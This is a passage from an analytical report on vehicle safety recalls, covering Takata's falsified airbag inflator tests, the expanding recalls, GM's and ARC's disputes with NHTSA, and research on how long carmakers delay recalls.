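| Manipulation was widespread and outlasted the first recalls | The most serious cases were in 2000 | Falsification from about 2000 to 2015 |
| The emails of 2004 and 2006 reported real manipulation | One allegation was unsubstantiated, the other overblown | Falsification in those years, but not these particular cases |
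| Takata gave Honda altered results in 2010 | The design never went into production | Withholding of test data from carmakers from about 2008, but not this particular case |
| The manipulation casts doubt on the safety of all its ammonium nitrate inflators | It had no link to the recalled defects | Carmakers would not have bought the inflators as they were, but no link to the deaths |

The staff were therefore right about the scale of the falsification, and Takata's reply that the worst of it happened in 2000 now looks misleading. The plea does not settle the staff's broader suggestion that Takata "perhaps" operated with utter disregard for safety, which is a judgement about motive.

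The evidence that Takata cut back on safety audits is weaker. Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote in their first report, published in June 2015, that internal emails "suggest" Takata "may have" put profit before safety by halting global safety audits for financial reasons. Takata admitted nothing about audits in its plea. The term "safety audits" is also ambiguous, because a company that presses explosive propellant has to audit worker safety as well as product safety. If the audits covered the inflators, stopping them would have removed one of the few ways for people outside a plant to learn what its engineers were complaining about.

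### What Honda knew and what it depended on Takata to tell it

Prosecutors treated the carmakers as victims of the fraud, and Takata did deceive them about its test data. But carmakers heard about crashes first, and Takata depended on them for that information. Honda was the most important source, since all but one of the 16 deaths counted by February 2017 had occurred in Honda cars, according to Fortune (2017).

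Honda gave two accounts of when it told Takata about the first rupture in the United States, in which a driver's inflator burst in Alabama in May 2004. In 2009, Honda told NHTSA that it had learned of the rupture and alerted Takata that same May. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, it confirmed that it had first told Takata in May 2005. Takata then received four photographs but never the inflator. One of its engineers noticed rust and suggested that moisture might have damaged the propellant, which is close to what investigators concluded years later, but he had nothing to test. Another inflator burst in Texas in January 2008, and Takata did not hear of it until September.

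Honda needed Takata's production records to identify which cars had suspect propellant, and it had to trust Takata's account of its own tests. When the two companies began investigating the 2007 ruptures together, Takata assured Honda that the validation reports showed "no issues", so Honda had no reason to ask about the failures in 2000.

Honda did more than receive Takata's reports, however. In October 1999 a PSDI ruptured during a test at Honda's own facilities, and Takata blamed the welding. In November 2007 Honda asked Takata to estimate what would happen without a recall. Takata answered that three to five more inflators might rupture over the next eight years if the failure rate stayed constant. That assumption was badly wrong because the propellant deteriorates with age. Even so, a year before it recalled the first cars, Honda had an estimate that more people would be exposed to exploding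 inflators.

In September 2009, Honda assured NHTSA that its recalls covered every vehicle the defect could affect, but it had to expand them five months later. NHTSA closed its investigation in May 2010 because it had too little evidence that Honda had been late in making decisions "on information it was provided". NHTSA was judging Honda by what Takata had chosen to tell Honda, and did not know how unreliable that information was.

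Others blame Honda more directly. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) accuses both Honda and Takata of misleading NHTSA in 2009. Car owners sued Honda and other carmakers, alleging that the companies had known about the defect for years. Kevin Dean, a lawyer for some of the victims, objected that the facts in Takata's plea were incomplete and misleading and could help carmakers escape liability. His clients had an interest in that argument, but the plea was negotiated between Takata and the prosecutors, and neither needed to establish what Honda knew.

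Honda has a good defence for fitting the inflators, since Takata gave it false reports. The defence is weaker for the years after 2004, because Honda did not need accurate test data to know that a canister had burst in one of its cars. By law, carmakers and parts makers must both notify NHTSA of safety defects. In practice, though, NHTSA questioned Honda about its recalls in August 2009, learned that Honda had relied on Takata, and had to send Takata a second set of questions.

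## How Takata's recalls grew while the cause was uncertain

Falsified test data help explain why carmakers bought Takata's inflators, but not why they took so long to recall all the dangerous ones. For years nobody knew for certain what made the inflators burst. A recall has to name particular cars, so carmakers chose them using the explanation that seemed best at the time, and they repeatedly found the same danger in cars they had left out.

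| When | Accepted explanation | Cars left out | What overturned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Mistakes in making the propellant at one plant | Hondas with inflators from other production dates | Inflators outside the recalled dates burst |
| 2013 | Faulty presses and damp storage during production | Cars with similar inflators made at other times | More ruptures outside the recalled ranges |
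| Mid-2014 | Humidity where the car is kept | Cars in drier states | An inflator failed outside the humid areas |
| May 2016 | Ammonium nitrate without a drying agent ages in heat and humidity | Cars whose inflators contain a drying agent | Long-term testing found damage in some of those too |
| November 2026 | Some inflators with a drying agent also age | Most other cars with a drying agent | Nothing yet, but carmakers are still testing |

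### Boundaries drawn around known failures

A manufacturing fault was a reasonable first guess, because some inflators do burst for that reason. A Takata inflator exploded in a 2009 Nissan Cube because of a bad weld, a fault confined to a single lot. Nissan's recall of about 48,000 cars led NHTSA to close its investigation, according to *Nissan Cube Airbag Recall Closes Federal Investigation*.

A narrow recall can also make the explanation behind it look correct. Carmakers naturally defined each recall to include the inflators that had already burst, so the cars left out had no known ruptures, whatever the real cause was. By 2008, only a few inflators had ruptured, and many explanations would have fitted those cases.

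By 2014 the pattern pointed to climate, and IBTimes UK's *US Regulator Expands Faulty Takata Airbags Warning to Over Six Million Cars* describes the concern as inflators exposed to consistently high humidity. Honda, Nissan and Mazda recalled more than two million vehicles in June 2014. Fortune (2014) reported that the regional recalls in the United States reached about 7.8 million vehicles from ten carmakers.

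Humidity does speed up the damage, so this explanation was partly right. But limiting the recalls to humid areas treated the lower risk elsewhere as no risk. Ruptures start later when propellant deteriorates more slowly, so drier states probably had a clean record in 2014 partly because their inflators hadn't aged enough. On November 18 of that year, NHTSA demanded a national recall after an inflator failed outside the humid areas. The following May, Takata filed four new defect notices for inflators in twelve manufacturers' vehicles.

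### What the root-cause studies found

Ten carmakers hired a team of rocket scientists to find the cause. After a year's work, the team reported in February 2016 that humidity, design and manufacturing problems, and the use of ammonium nitrate had combined to make the inflators burst, according to NHPR's *Scientists Discover What Made Takata Air Bags Explode*. Each earlier explanation was therefore partly right.

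NHTSA's *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (2020) gives the fullest account of the damage. It draws on the work of Harold Blomquist, a propellant chemist the agency consulted.

1. As the propellant ages, its pressed wafers swell and become less dense, and pores and cracks open in them.

2. When the airbag fires, the propellant has more surface to burn, so it produces gas faster.

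3. The vents can't widen to release the extra gas, and the canister bursts.

Once the cause was clear, NHTSA stopped limiting the recalls by production date. Its May 2016 order covered every front inflator that used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent. The agency divided the country into three zones, from the hot, humid Zone A (the Gulf Coast states, California, Hawaii and others) to the cool northern Zone C, and used age and location to decide who should get replacement parts first. Takata declared the last scheduled batch, 10 million inflators, defective in January 2020. The Associated Press suggested, in a report carried by the television station WHDH, that this might end the series of recalls.

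By July 2018 Takata had records of more than 387,000 tests or inspections of used inflators. Most types ruptured in well under 1 per cent of firings. One type burst or reached an abnormally high pressure in 1.06 per cent of tests, and all its ruptures involved inflators between 9.4 and 10.3 years old. Another type, used in cars with cooler cabins, ruptured at a rate of 1 in 6,771. NHTSA wrote that in the hottest, most humid areas the danger first appears after more than ten years, but the ruptures at 9.4 years show that this threshold is approximate.

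### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

Failures this rare are easy to miss. Suppose engineers fire 1,000 inflators and none bursts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

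In a fleet of two million cars, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 6,000 inflators that would burst if they fired, though most will never fire. GM estimated that passenger airbags had deployed in about 67,000 crashes among 5.9 million of its trucks, or one for every 88 trucks. At that rate, about 70 of the 6,000 would burst in a crash. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the engineers would need 300,000 tests without a rupture.

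The calculation also assumes that the tested inflators are like the rest of the fleet, which is wrong if the part gets worse with age and the engineers test mostly newer ones. Suppose inflators never burst in their first ten years, but one in 100 would burst after that. If only 50 of the 1,000 test inflators are more than ten years old, the chance of seeing no rupture is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. The other 950 tests could not detect the danger, even though those inflators would also become dangerous if they stayed in their cars.

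### GM's case for exempting its trucks

GM relied on clean tests when it asked NHTSA to exempt 5.9 million pickups and SUVs, from model years 2007 to 2014, from the Takata recall. Takata began declaring their passenger inflators defective, in stages, in May 2016. That November, GM filed the first of four petitions arguing that the defect was "inconsequential" to safety in these vehicles. The law allows such an exemption, but NHTSA knew of only three earlier requests involving a defect and had granted one, for a misprinted weight label on a motorcycle.

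General Motors asked for time until August 2017 to finish its tests. It told NHTSA that its engineers and suppliers were already designing replacement inflators, so waiting would not delay a repair if the trucks needed one.

GM had a serious technical case. Its inflators used 8-millimetre wafers, while many other Takata inflators used 11-millimetre wafers, and GM argued that thinner wafers aged more slowly and burned more predictably. The inflators also had larger vents relative to their amount of propellant, and steel end caps that GM said kept moisture out. GM's trucks had large cabins and sun-absorbing glass, which should have kept the inflators cooler.

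Takata fired more than 4,200 inflators from these trucks, most of them from Zone A, and none ruptured. GM also knew of no rupture in the 67,000 crashes. It then hired Orbital ATK, a maker of rocket motors, to age new inflators in a laboratory through 1,960 cycles of heating and cooling, which GM equated with 35 years in Miami. Some contained about twice as much moisture as anyone had measured in a truck from Zone A, but none ruptured. For the riskier of its two inflator types, GM estimated that the chance of a rupture with a passenger in the seat was no more than 1 in 3.4 million over the inflator's life. If that was right, recalling the whole fleet would prevent at most one or two such ruptures.

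NHTSA and Blomquist found several weaknesses in this case.

- **Design.** At least 21 other types of Takata inflator had the thinner wafers, and some of those had burst. A mid-sized pickup from another maker had also had a rupture, despite a smaller and apparently cooler cabin.

- **Near misses.** Four inflators from GM's 2007 trucks had reached abnormally high pressures in tests, and one came close to bursting. GM's third petition claimed that none had shown raised pressure, but the fourth claimed only that none had ruptured.

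- **Artificial ageing.** The laboratory inflators did not develop the pores and cracks that engineers find in old ones. GM had counted 56 cycles as a year, apparently because Miami has about 56 days a year above 90°F (32°C), but propellant also deteriorates on cooler days.

- **Cabin temperature.** Orbital ATK's model gave the riskier type no chance of rupturing at 30 years if the cabin stayed below 60°C, about 1 in 8 between 60 and 65°C, and near certainty above that. GM placed all its trucks in the coolest group, although its own measurements suggested that at least one model belonged in a hotter one.

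GM and NHTSA also chose different inflators for comparison. GM calculated that if the riskier type had been as dangerous as other makers' Takata inflators of similar age, its tests would have had a 1 in 347 chance of producing no ruptures. This is good evidence that GM's inflators were safer than average. NHTSA instead pointed to a nearly identical inflator in another maker's vehicles, the one that ruptured at a rate of 1 in 6,771. At that rate, Takata's tests of 2,235 inflators of the riskier type from Zone A would have produced no rupture about 72 per cent of the time. GM's tests could therefore rule out the level of risk found in a typical Takata inflator, but not a small, growing risk.

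One of NHTSA's weaker objections was that GM had tested only 0.07 per cent of its trucks. The reliability of a random sample depends on how many inflators are in it and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. The agency's objection that the tests covered too few old inflators was stronger.

NHTSA denied GM's petitions in November 2020. It did not have to show that GM's trucks were as dangerous as other cars, because the law required GM to prove that the defect was unimportant to safety. GM still believed that the science did not justify a recall, but agreed to conduct one (General Motors, 2020). NHTSA also denied a similar petition from Ford in *Ford Motor Company; Denial of Petition for Inconsequentiality*.

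GM's use of uncertainty was mostly honest. Unlike in the ignition switch case, GM told the regulator about the problem and submitted thousands of pages of evidence, much of which NHTSA posted for public comment. But GM chose comparison inflators that were known to age quickly, and it overstated its test results in the third petition. The four-year dispute also benefited GM, because it put off an expensive recall while the oldest trucks aged from about nine to about 13 years. Nobody knew of a rupture in these trucks during that time, so the delay may have hurt no one, but GM could not have been sure of that when it asked for more time.

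### The dispute over ARC's inflators

ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, makes inflators that fill airbags with stored gas through a single opening. NHTSA began investigating them in 2015, after ruptures injured two drivers. The agency came to suspect that welding debris could block the opening, raising the pressure until the canister burst. In April 2023 it asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators, and later reduced the figure to 52 million because manufacturers had overcounted. ARC Automotive (2023) refused in a letter that May.

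ARC argued that random "one-off" manufacturing faults caused the ruptures and that carmakers had dealt with them by recalling particular lots, according to TRT World's *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*. *Airbag Company Opts Not to Recall 67 Million Inflators* (DeMattia, 2023) reports that the company had made the inflators over 18 years on several production lines, and that it said welding debris did not cause two of the seven ruptures on the road. ARC also questioned NHTSA's authority to order a parts maker to hold a recall. CBT News quotes its argument that the law does not require equipment "to never experience a failure in the field", only protection against unreasonable risks.

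Carmakers had their own evidence. CBT News reported that Fiat Chrysler had 4.9 million older cars with these inflators and knew of one rupture, in 2009, which it attributed to a unique cause. GM recalled nearly a million vehicles in May 2023 after a rupture injured a driver, but it opposed the wider recall. GM estimated that the wider recall would affect up to 15 per cent of all registered vehicles in the country, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. to extend airbag probe rather than require vehicle recall* (2024).

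NHTSA restated its case in its *Supplemental Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2024). By then it had broadened its explanation to include weak welds, and it counted seven ruptures on US roads and 23 in testing. It conceded that the overwhelming majority of the inflators would never rupture. But according to ABC News' *US retreats from massive air bag recall*, all of them were welded by the same process, and the only way to find out which would rupture was to fire them.

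If airbags in the 50 million or so vehicles fired as often as the passenger airbags in GM's trucks, about 570,000 have deployed, and seven ruptures would be about one in every 80,000 deployments. This rough estimate is probably too high, because many of these cars are older than GM's trucks and have had more time to crash. The risk per car is therefore very small, although two people have died in the United States and Canada.

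NHTSA's best evidence for the welding theory is also weaker than it looks. The agency knew of no ruptures in inflators made after January 2018, when ARC finished installing scopes that check for welding debris. But only seven inflators had ruptured on US roads in about 15 years, so a few years without a rupture in the newest ones would be likely even if the scopes had made no difference. Three of the ruptures were in one model, the Chevrolet Traverse, which is more than one would expect if all the inflators shared the same small risk. This supports the carmakers' argument that plants and designs differ.

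ARC's position, however, did not explain how recalling single lots would prevent further ruptures. If the faults really were random, the next rupture could come from any lot, so recalling the lot that produced the last one would do little to prevent it. If the faults were confined to certain lots, ARC needed a way to find the others before they burst. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. steps toward forcing recall of 52 million air bag inflators* (2023) reports that ARC told the government it could not be sure whether more inflators would rupture. That was honest, but it is hard to reconcile with ARC's claim that carmakers had already dealt with the problem properly.

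In December 2024 NHTSA backed away from a general recall because it wanted to learn more about the differences between inflators, vehicles and factories. No general recall appears to have followed, but carmakers have continued to recall small groups of cars. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 3,493 Elantras (Schlee, 2026, *Hyundai Recalls 2015-2016 Elantra*). Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company, had cut open inflators for Hyundai and by December 2024 had found abnormal propellant in some, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. ClubAlfa's *The unintended "explosive" legacy of the Hyundai Elantra* reports that Hyundai had confirmed no ruptures.

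The Hyundai finding gives both sides a little support. ARC was probably right that its inflators share no single fault, since bad propellant is a different problem from bad welds. But Hyundai found a dangerous batch by looking for one, which suggests that there may be others nobody has looked for.

### When to act without a root cause

By mid-February 2016, carmakers had recalled more than 29 million Takata inflators, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff. Scientists working for ten carmakers had not yet announced why the inflators burst. A firm can therefore recall a part before finding the complete root cause that GM's staff wanted in 2012.

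A firm that acts before it understands a fault may install the same fault again. Honda replaced many of its first recalled inflators with new ones from Takata and later had to recall those cars again, WHDH reported. In March 2019 Honda recalled about 1.1 million more cars because the replacement inflators, which contained a drying agent, might also rupture, according to CollisionWeek. Many of the early replacements were probably still worth fitting, because if an inflator becomes dangerous only after about ten years, a new one with the same flaw protects the driver for most of that time.

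How long a firm can reasonably study a pattern depends heavily on how the risk changes in the meantime. Takata's inflators grew more dangerous every year, so each year of study exposed people to more risk than the last. A bad weld is there from the start, so the risk in each crash should stay roughly constant. ARC and its customers therefore had a better case for further study than Takata's customers did, if the fault really was in the welds. A firm that can't tell whether its fault gets worse with age should begin by testing its oldest parts.

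The handling of Takata's inflators with a drying agent is a good example of careful waiting. In May 2020 NHTSA decided not to recall most of them, and a coalition of carmakers agreed to keep testing them. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the agency had relied on industry data without doing its own research (MarketBeat, 2020). In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of 30 million vehicles with Takata inflators (Insurance Journal, 2022).

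On November 19, 2026, Honda decided to recall 810,592 cars from model years 2012 and 2013, according to Infobae's *Más de 810.000 vehículos deberán revisar sus airbags en Estados Unidos* (2026). Sada El-Balad's *كابوس تاكاتا يطارد هوندا مجددًا.. استدعاء ما يقرب من مليون سيارة* (2026) reports that Honda had been studying the cars' airbag inflators since June 2020 and wanted to act before damage to their propellant grew worse by 2027. None of these inflators was known to have burst, whereas the earlier Takata recalls had often expanded only after a rupture.

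Honda's recall covers only cars sold or registered in the 14 states and territories of Zone A, so it has the same kind of geographic limit that failed in 2014. This time, however, carmakers are still testing inflators, according to an NHTSA statement reported by the news site bdnews24, and can widen the recall if they find damage outside Zone A. Honda plans to start writing to owners on December 18 and to write again when a permanent repair is available for each car, so owners will learn of the danger without having to wait for replacement parts.

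## What data on many recalls show about delay

The ignition switch and Takata inflator cases became famous because the delays were long and people died, so they are a poor guide to how long a carmaker usually takes to act on a fault. To find out what is typical, business researchers have studied the records of hundreds or thousands of recalls. Their main difficulty is that outsiders can see when a carmaker recalled a car but not when the company first knew about the fault.

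### How long a recall usually takes

*The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) studied 2,120 US recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018. A maker's recall report to NHTSA must include a chronology of the main events behind the decision to recall. The researchers treated the first date in each chronology as the day the maker became aware of the defect, and counted the days from then to the recall. They left out only the 97 recalls whose reports had no usable chronology.

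The average delay was 282 days, or about nine months. Makers' averages ranged from 124 days for Jaguar to 733 for Suzuki. GM's average of 160 days was the fourth shortest, although its 198 recalls took from 5 to 2,581 days. The ignition switch delay therefore happened at a company that was usually fairly quick.

GM filed its first switch recall 626 days after tests had confirmed the fault, about 100 days less than the average delay for a Suzuki or Mitsubishi recall. But the comparison favors GM, because the other makers' delays are counted from the first event they reported, which could be a single warning from a supplier.

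Recalls of more vehicles took much longer.

| Vehicles in the recall | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 125 days |
| 1,001 to 2,500 | 213 days |
| 10,001 to 25,000 | 299 days |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 446 days |
| Over 500,000 | 571 days |

A larger recall costs more, so a maker has more reason to hesitate. But smaller recalls are probably also easier to decide on. In April 2015, for example, a supplier told GM about an error on one of the supplier's assembly machines and could identify the affected steering gears. GM decided on a recall 59 days later. Delay can also make a recall larger, because a maker that keeps building 500 faulty cars a day adds 100,000 cars in 200 working days. The table can't separate these explanations.

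The same data allow a rough test of whether committees slow recalls down. The researchers counted the events in each chronology, 5.1 on average, and found no consistent link between a maker's number of events and its speed. Fiat Chrysler averaged 7.2 events and 250 days per recall, while Mitsubishi averaged 4.4 events and 732 days. Across the 27 makers' averages, the correlation between events and days is only about 0.2, and it almost disappears without Suzuki. This suggests that a procedure with more steps is not necessarily slower, but it is weak evidence about committees in particular, because an event can be a test or a complaint as well as a meeting.

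### The date on which a maker first knew

Makers report their own awareness dates, and a slow maker has a reason to report a late one. GM opened its first inquiry into the Cobalt's stalls in November 2004, more than 3,300 days before the first switch recall. Yet no GM recall in the data took longer than 2,581 days. Either the switch recalls are missing from the data, or their listed awareness dates are no earlier than January 2007, about two years after that inquiry began.

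Astvansh and colleagues checked the makers' awareness dates against 1.6 million complaints that drivers and others had sent to NHTSA. For 109 recalls, they found earlier complaints that might be about the same defect. After reading the complaints, they kept 21 of those recalls, or 1 per cent of all the recalls. Using the complaint dates instead of the awareness dates would lengthen the average delay by only 4.5 days.

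The researchers consider this strong support for the makers' dates. It is reassuring about ordinary recalls, but the dates are probably least reliable where a company had reason to conceal what it knew. The check could catch a maker only if somebody had already complained to NHTSA about the relevant component. It could not detect a failed test or a lawsuit, and GM's early evidence about its switch included both.

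### Defects that never enter the data

If a maker says nothing about a defect until the last affected car is scrapped, there is no recall, so studies of recalls don't include the delay. They also leave out delays that haven't ended yet, as did the averages that GM showed NHTSA in November 2013.

Selection of this kind can reverse a finding. Meike Eilert and three colleagues found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the defect was more severe (Vath, 2017, *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*). Satish Jayachandran, one of the four, suggested that people inside a company communicate badly about a serious problem because nobody wants to own up to it, and that a serious problem needs more investigation before the company can be sure of having fixed it. Both reasons would fit the GM case.

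Eilert's team studied 381 NHTSA investigations between 1999 and 2012, which led to 201 recalls, and measured delay from the day each investigation opened. The sample therefore excluded cars that makers recalled before NHTSA opened an investigation.

| | 100 severe defects | 100 minor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled before NHTSA investigates | 80, after 60 days | 20, after 60 days |
| Recalled after NHTSA investigates | 20, after 400 days | 80, after 300 days |
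| Average over all the defects | 128 days | 252 days |
| Average in a study of investigations | 400 days | 300 days |

In this example, makers recall severe defects about twice as fast as minor ones, but a study of investigations would find that they recall severe defects more slowly. Nobody has shown that real recalls follow this pattern, but many do happen before any investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations, often because makers had agreed to a recall after talking to its staff, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

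The choice of starting date also matters. Eilert's study counted from the start of an investigation and found that Toyota was the fastest maker, with an average of 214 days. Astvansh and colleagues counted from when the maker itself became aware of the problem, and covered a later period. They found that Toyota averaged 429 days, one of the longer averages.

NHTSA's choices narrow the sample further. The DOT inspector general testified to the Senate in 2015 that the agency emphasised problems most likely to end in a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) complain that research has looked almost exclusively at the investigations and inspections that did lead to one. That leaves very little research on suspicions that NHTSA considered and dropped, as it did with GM's airbags in 2007.

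### Whether waiting pays

Carmakers may also time their recalls to protect their share price. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2021), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 per cent came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67 per cent larger than for later ones, which gives a carmaker a reason to wait for a rival to announce a recall first.

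The researchers identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In its usual form, the rate of recalls at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where μ is the background rate, the *tᵢ* are the dates of earlier recalls, α is the jump in the rate after each recall, and β sets how fast the jump fades. If α is zero, recalls do not set each other off.

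Some bunching would happen even then. The sample averages one recall every 5.6 days, and if recalls came at random at a constant rate, about 6 per cent of the gaps between them would last 16 days or more. The model is meant to allow for this, but it can misclassify recalls with a shared cause as imitation. When one supplier's part fails in several makers' cars, as Takata's inflators did, the makers may all file within weeks without any of them timing its recall to attract less notice. Nearly half the recalls in the 2009–2018 data involved a supplier.

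Roddel (2021), announcing the study for the University of Notre Dame, refers to "unnecessary delays". If makers wait for one another, the wait is probably short, because rivals' recalls are so frequent. This could explain a delay of some weeks, but not GM's 20 months. Roddel also reports a co-author's point that NHTSA, unlike the Food and Drug Administration, does not require firms to give the date they became aware of a defect. The chronologies in the recall reports provide similar information, but the maker chooses where they begin.

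Results from other studies differ on whether waiting is profitable. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, compared recalls from 2010 to 2015 with those of competing models. They used an event study, which looks for unusual changes in a measure such as the share price around an announcement. They found that recalling later than a competitor helped a firm, though with diminishing returns, and that recalling first had advantages for sales. Eilert's team found that the longer a firm took to recall, the worse the effect on its share price.

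These results may not conflict, because waiting a few weeks for a competitor is different from resisting for months after NHTSA has opened an investigation. Eilert's result is also hard to interpret because her team found longer delays for severe defects, so investors who penalized a late recall may have been reacting partly to the defect. Investors also can't punish a delay they never learn about, so these studies leave out the cases in which waiting worked best for the company.

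Kumar and his co-authors also measured the time between a maker notifying NHTSA and telling owners that a repair was ready, and found that a long gap hurt the firm. This gives a maker a financial reason to withhold the notice until it has the parts. GM's quality director made a similar argument for waiting in December 2013, but he based it on the customers' interests.

Mao, Dong and Lee's *Before It's Too Late* uses a mathematical model to try to explain which firms would delay a recall. In the model, a profit-maximising firm that has noticed a possible defect chooses how hard to investigate and when to recall.

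1. If the firm notices the defect early in the product's life, most of its sales are still to come, and publicity about a recall would damage them.

2. If each sale earns a lot compared with the cost of recalling one unit, the firm gains by continuing to sell and recalling later.

3. A firm that would consider a late recall puts less effort into investigating.

4. It reduces that effort further when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall.

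The fourth result is the most worrying, because it means a firm may search least for a danger when that danger is most probable. The researchers found supporting evidence in data from the car industry. But the model fits GM rather badly. In 2004 the Cobalt was new and GM had years of sales to protect, but its engineers did not think they had a safety problem. By spring 2012, when they knew there was one, GM had stopped building the affected cars, which date from 2003 to 2011 according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Its motive for delay would have had to be something else, such as the cost of the recall or the company's reputation.

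### Reforms at GM and new penalties

In 2014 GM put a single vice president in charge of vehicle safety. It also added 35 safety investigators, which addressed the stage where the switch case had stalled, and started Speak Up for Safety, a programme for employees to report hazards. Its 2015 agreement with prosecutors added an independent monitor, Bart Schwartz, who spent three years reviewing, among other things, how GM shared engineering data and decided on recalls.

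It is hard to tell from a programme's own figures whether it works. If employees report more hazards, they may be less afraid to speak, or there may be more hazards. A safety department with more investigators will also find more old problems.

Congress gave employees another way to raise safety concerns in December 2015, when it passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act. If information from employees or contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers or dealers helps NHTSA collect more than $1 million in penalties, they can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money. They must generally report the problem internally first if their company has a reporting system that protects them from retaliation, unless they have good reason not to. The law would have covered the engineers who objected to Takata's altered test reports.

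The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had told NHTSA that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. In November 2020 the two companies accepted penalties of $140 million and $70 million, but they had to pay only $81 million of the total immediately. The rest was money they had to spend on safety or would owe only if they broke the terms. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, the maximum share of what it had collected. He had first gone to the agency in 2016, so an employee considering doing the same could expect to wait about five years for an award.

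In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of $165 million, with $65 million due immediately, after NHTSA found it had been too slow to recall cars with defective rear-view cameras. According to Consumer Reports, Ford also has to review three years of recalls to check that they covered the right cars, build a system for tracing components to individual vehicles, and meet with NHTSA every quarter.

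These cases show that carmakers still recalled cars late after 2014, and that NHTSA was willing to penalise them. They can't show whether late recalls became rarer, because the number of penalties also depends on how closely NHTSA investigates. A penalty can also come years after the conduct, and Ford's came four years after the camera recall. The largest sums had more to do with deception than lateness. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion in 2014 for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA, according to testimony that year by the DOT Office of Inspector General.

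### NHTSA's own delays

NHTSA has long missed its own deadlines. The DOT Office of Inspector General had audited the agency's defects office in 2002, 2004 and 2011 before the GM case led to another audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015). According to Automotive Fleet, the 2015 audit criticised NHTSA's data analysis, the size and training of its staff, and its use of its powers over carmakers. The auditors made 17 recommendations.

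In a follow-up, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had not consistently applied the reforms recommended in 2011. For example, the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but not carried it out.

The 2023 audit measured delay directly by comparing the length of NHTSA's investigations with the agency's own targets. A regulation sets the deadline for NHTSA to answer petitions from the public to investigate a defect.

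| Type of case | Deadline or target | Average, cases from 2018–2019 | Average, cases from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |
| Public petition | 120 days | 339 days | 175 days (one case) |

When other types of inquiry are included, 26 of the 27 cases in the older sample and seven of the eight in the newer one missed their targets. The newer cases appear much faster, but half were still open when the auditors counted, and a case from 2021 had had less time to run than one from 2018. Eleven of the older cases were also still open, so both sets of averages will turn out to be too low.

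NHTSA's staff told the auditors that they were overwhelmed by correspondence, that manufacturers asked for extensions, and that rejecting a petition tactfully took time. In April 2021, one manufacturer asked for more time to submit answers due that June. NHTSA's managers agreed that month but did not tell the investigator, and the office completed the paperwork for the extension four months after the answers had been due. The agency rejected one petition 695 days after receiving it.

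More staff did not lead to more investigations. The NHTSA divisions that handle defects and recalls grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the agency opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 a year from 2015 to 2017. The DOT Office of Inspector General acknowledges that this count leaves out much of NHTSA's work on defects, since makers often recall cars after informal discussions with the agency. But it also found that 41 per cent of NHTSA's records on possible defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks, lacked the score that staff were supposed to use to decide which to pursue first.

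NHTSA's managers defended long investigations as thorough, much as GM's staff had. But a carmaker that reports late can owe millions of dollars, while NHTSA pays nothing for its own delays.

### Before and after 2014

Averaging the yearly figures published by Astvansh and colleagues, with equal weight for each year, gives a mean delay of 291 days for 2009 to 2013, before the reforms, and 278 days for 2015 to 2018, after them. This fall of 13 days is small compared with the variation between years, as the yearly averages ranged from 238 to 341 days. A rough 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 65 days to a rise of 39, so the reforms may have had a useful effect or none.

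In the same study, recalls that makers started themselves took 260 days on average before 2014 and 264 afterwards. The average for recalls that NHTSA had influenced fell from 473 days to 384, mostly because the earlier average includes 2011, when recalls took 776 days on average.

Successful reforms could even have made the averages worse. Suppose a maker issues ten recalls a year, each 200 days after learning of the defect. Under pressure, it also issues five overdue recalls for defects it has known about for 1,000 days. Its average for that year rises to 467 days, even though its conduct has improved. This may have happened at GM, which recalled tens of millions of cars for other faults in 2014. Makers may also have begun to write more candid chronologies. The average number of events they reported rose from 3.3 in 2009 to 5.6 in 2016, and a chronology that starts earlier makes the same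 recall look slower.

No published comparison appears to isolate the effect of any one reform. GM's new safety staff, the whistleblower law, higher penalties, NHTSA's reorganisation and the publicity about Takata all came within about two years. Most of them affected every carmaker, so there was no control group.

A better study would group defects by the date the maker learned of them, include those still under investigation, and test whether GM's delays shortened more than its competitors' did. Astvansh and his colleagues have published the dates for each recall, which would provide some of the data, but carmakers do not publish a list of the defects they are still investigating.

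## What experiments show about bad news, liability and hindsight

Recall statistics show how long carmakers took to issue recalls, but not why their employees hesitated. Experiments can test possible reasons one at a time by randomly assigning people to versions of a situation that differ in one respect. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on several habits that GM's and Takata's employees seem to have had.

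### Passing on bad news, and hearing it

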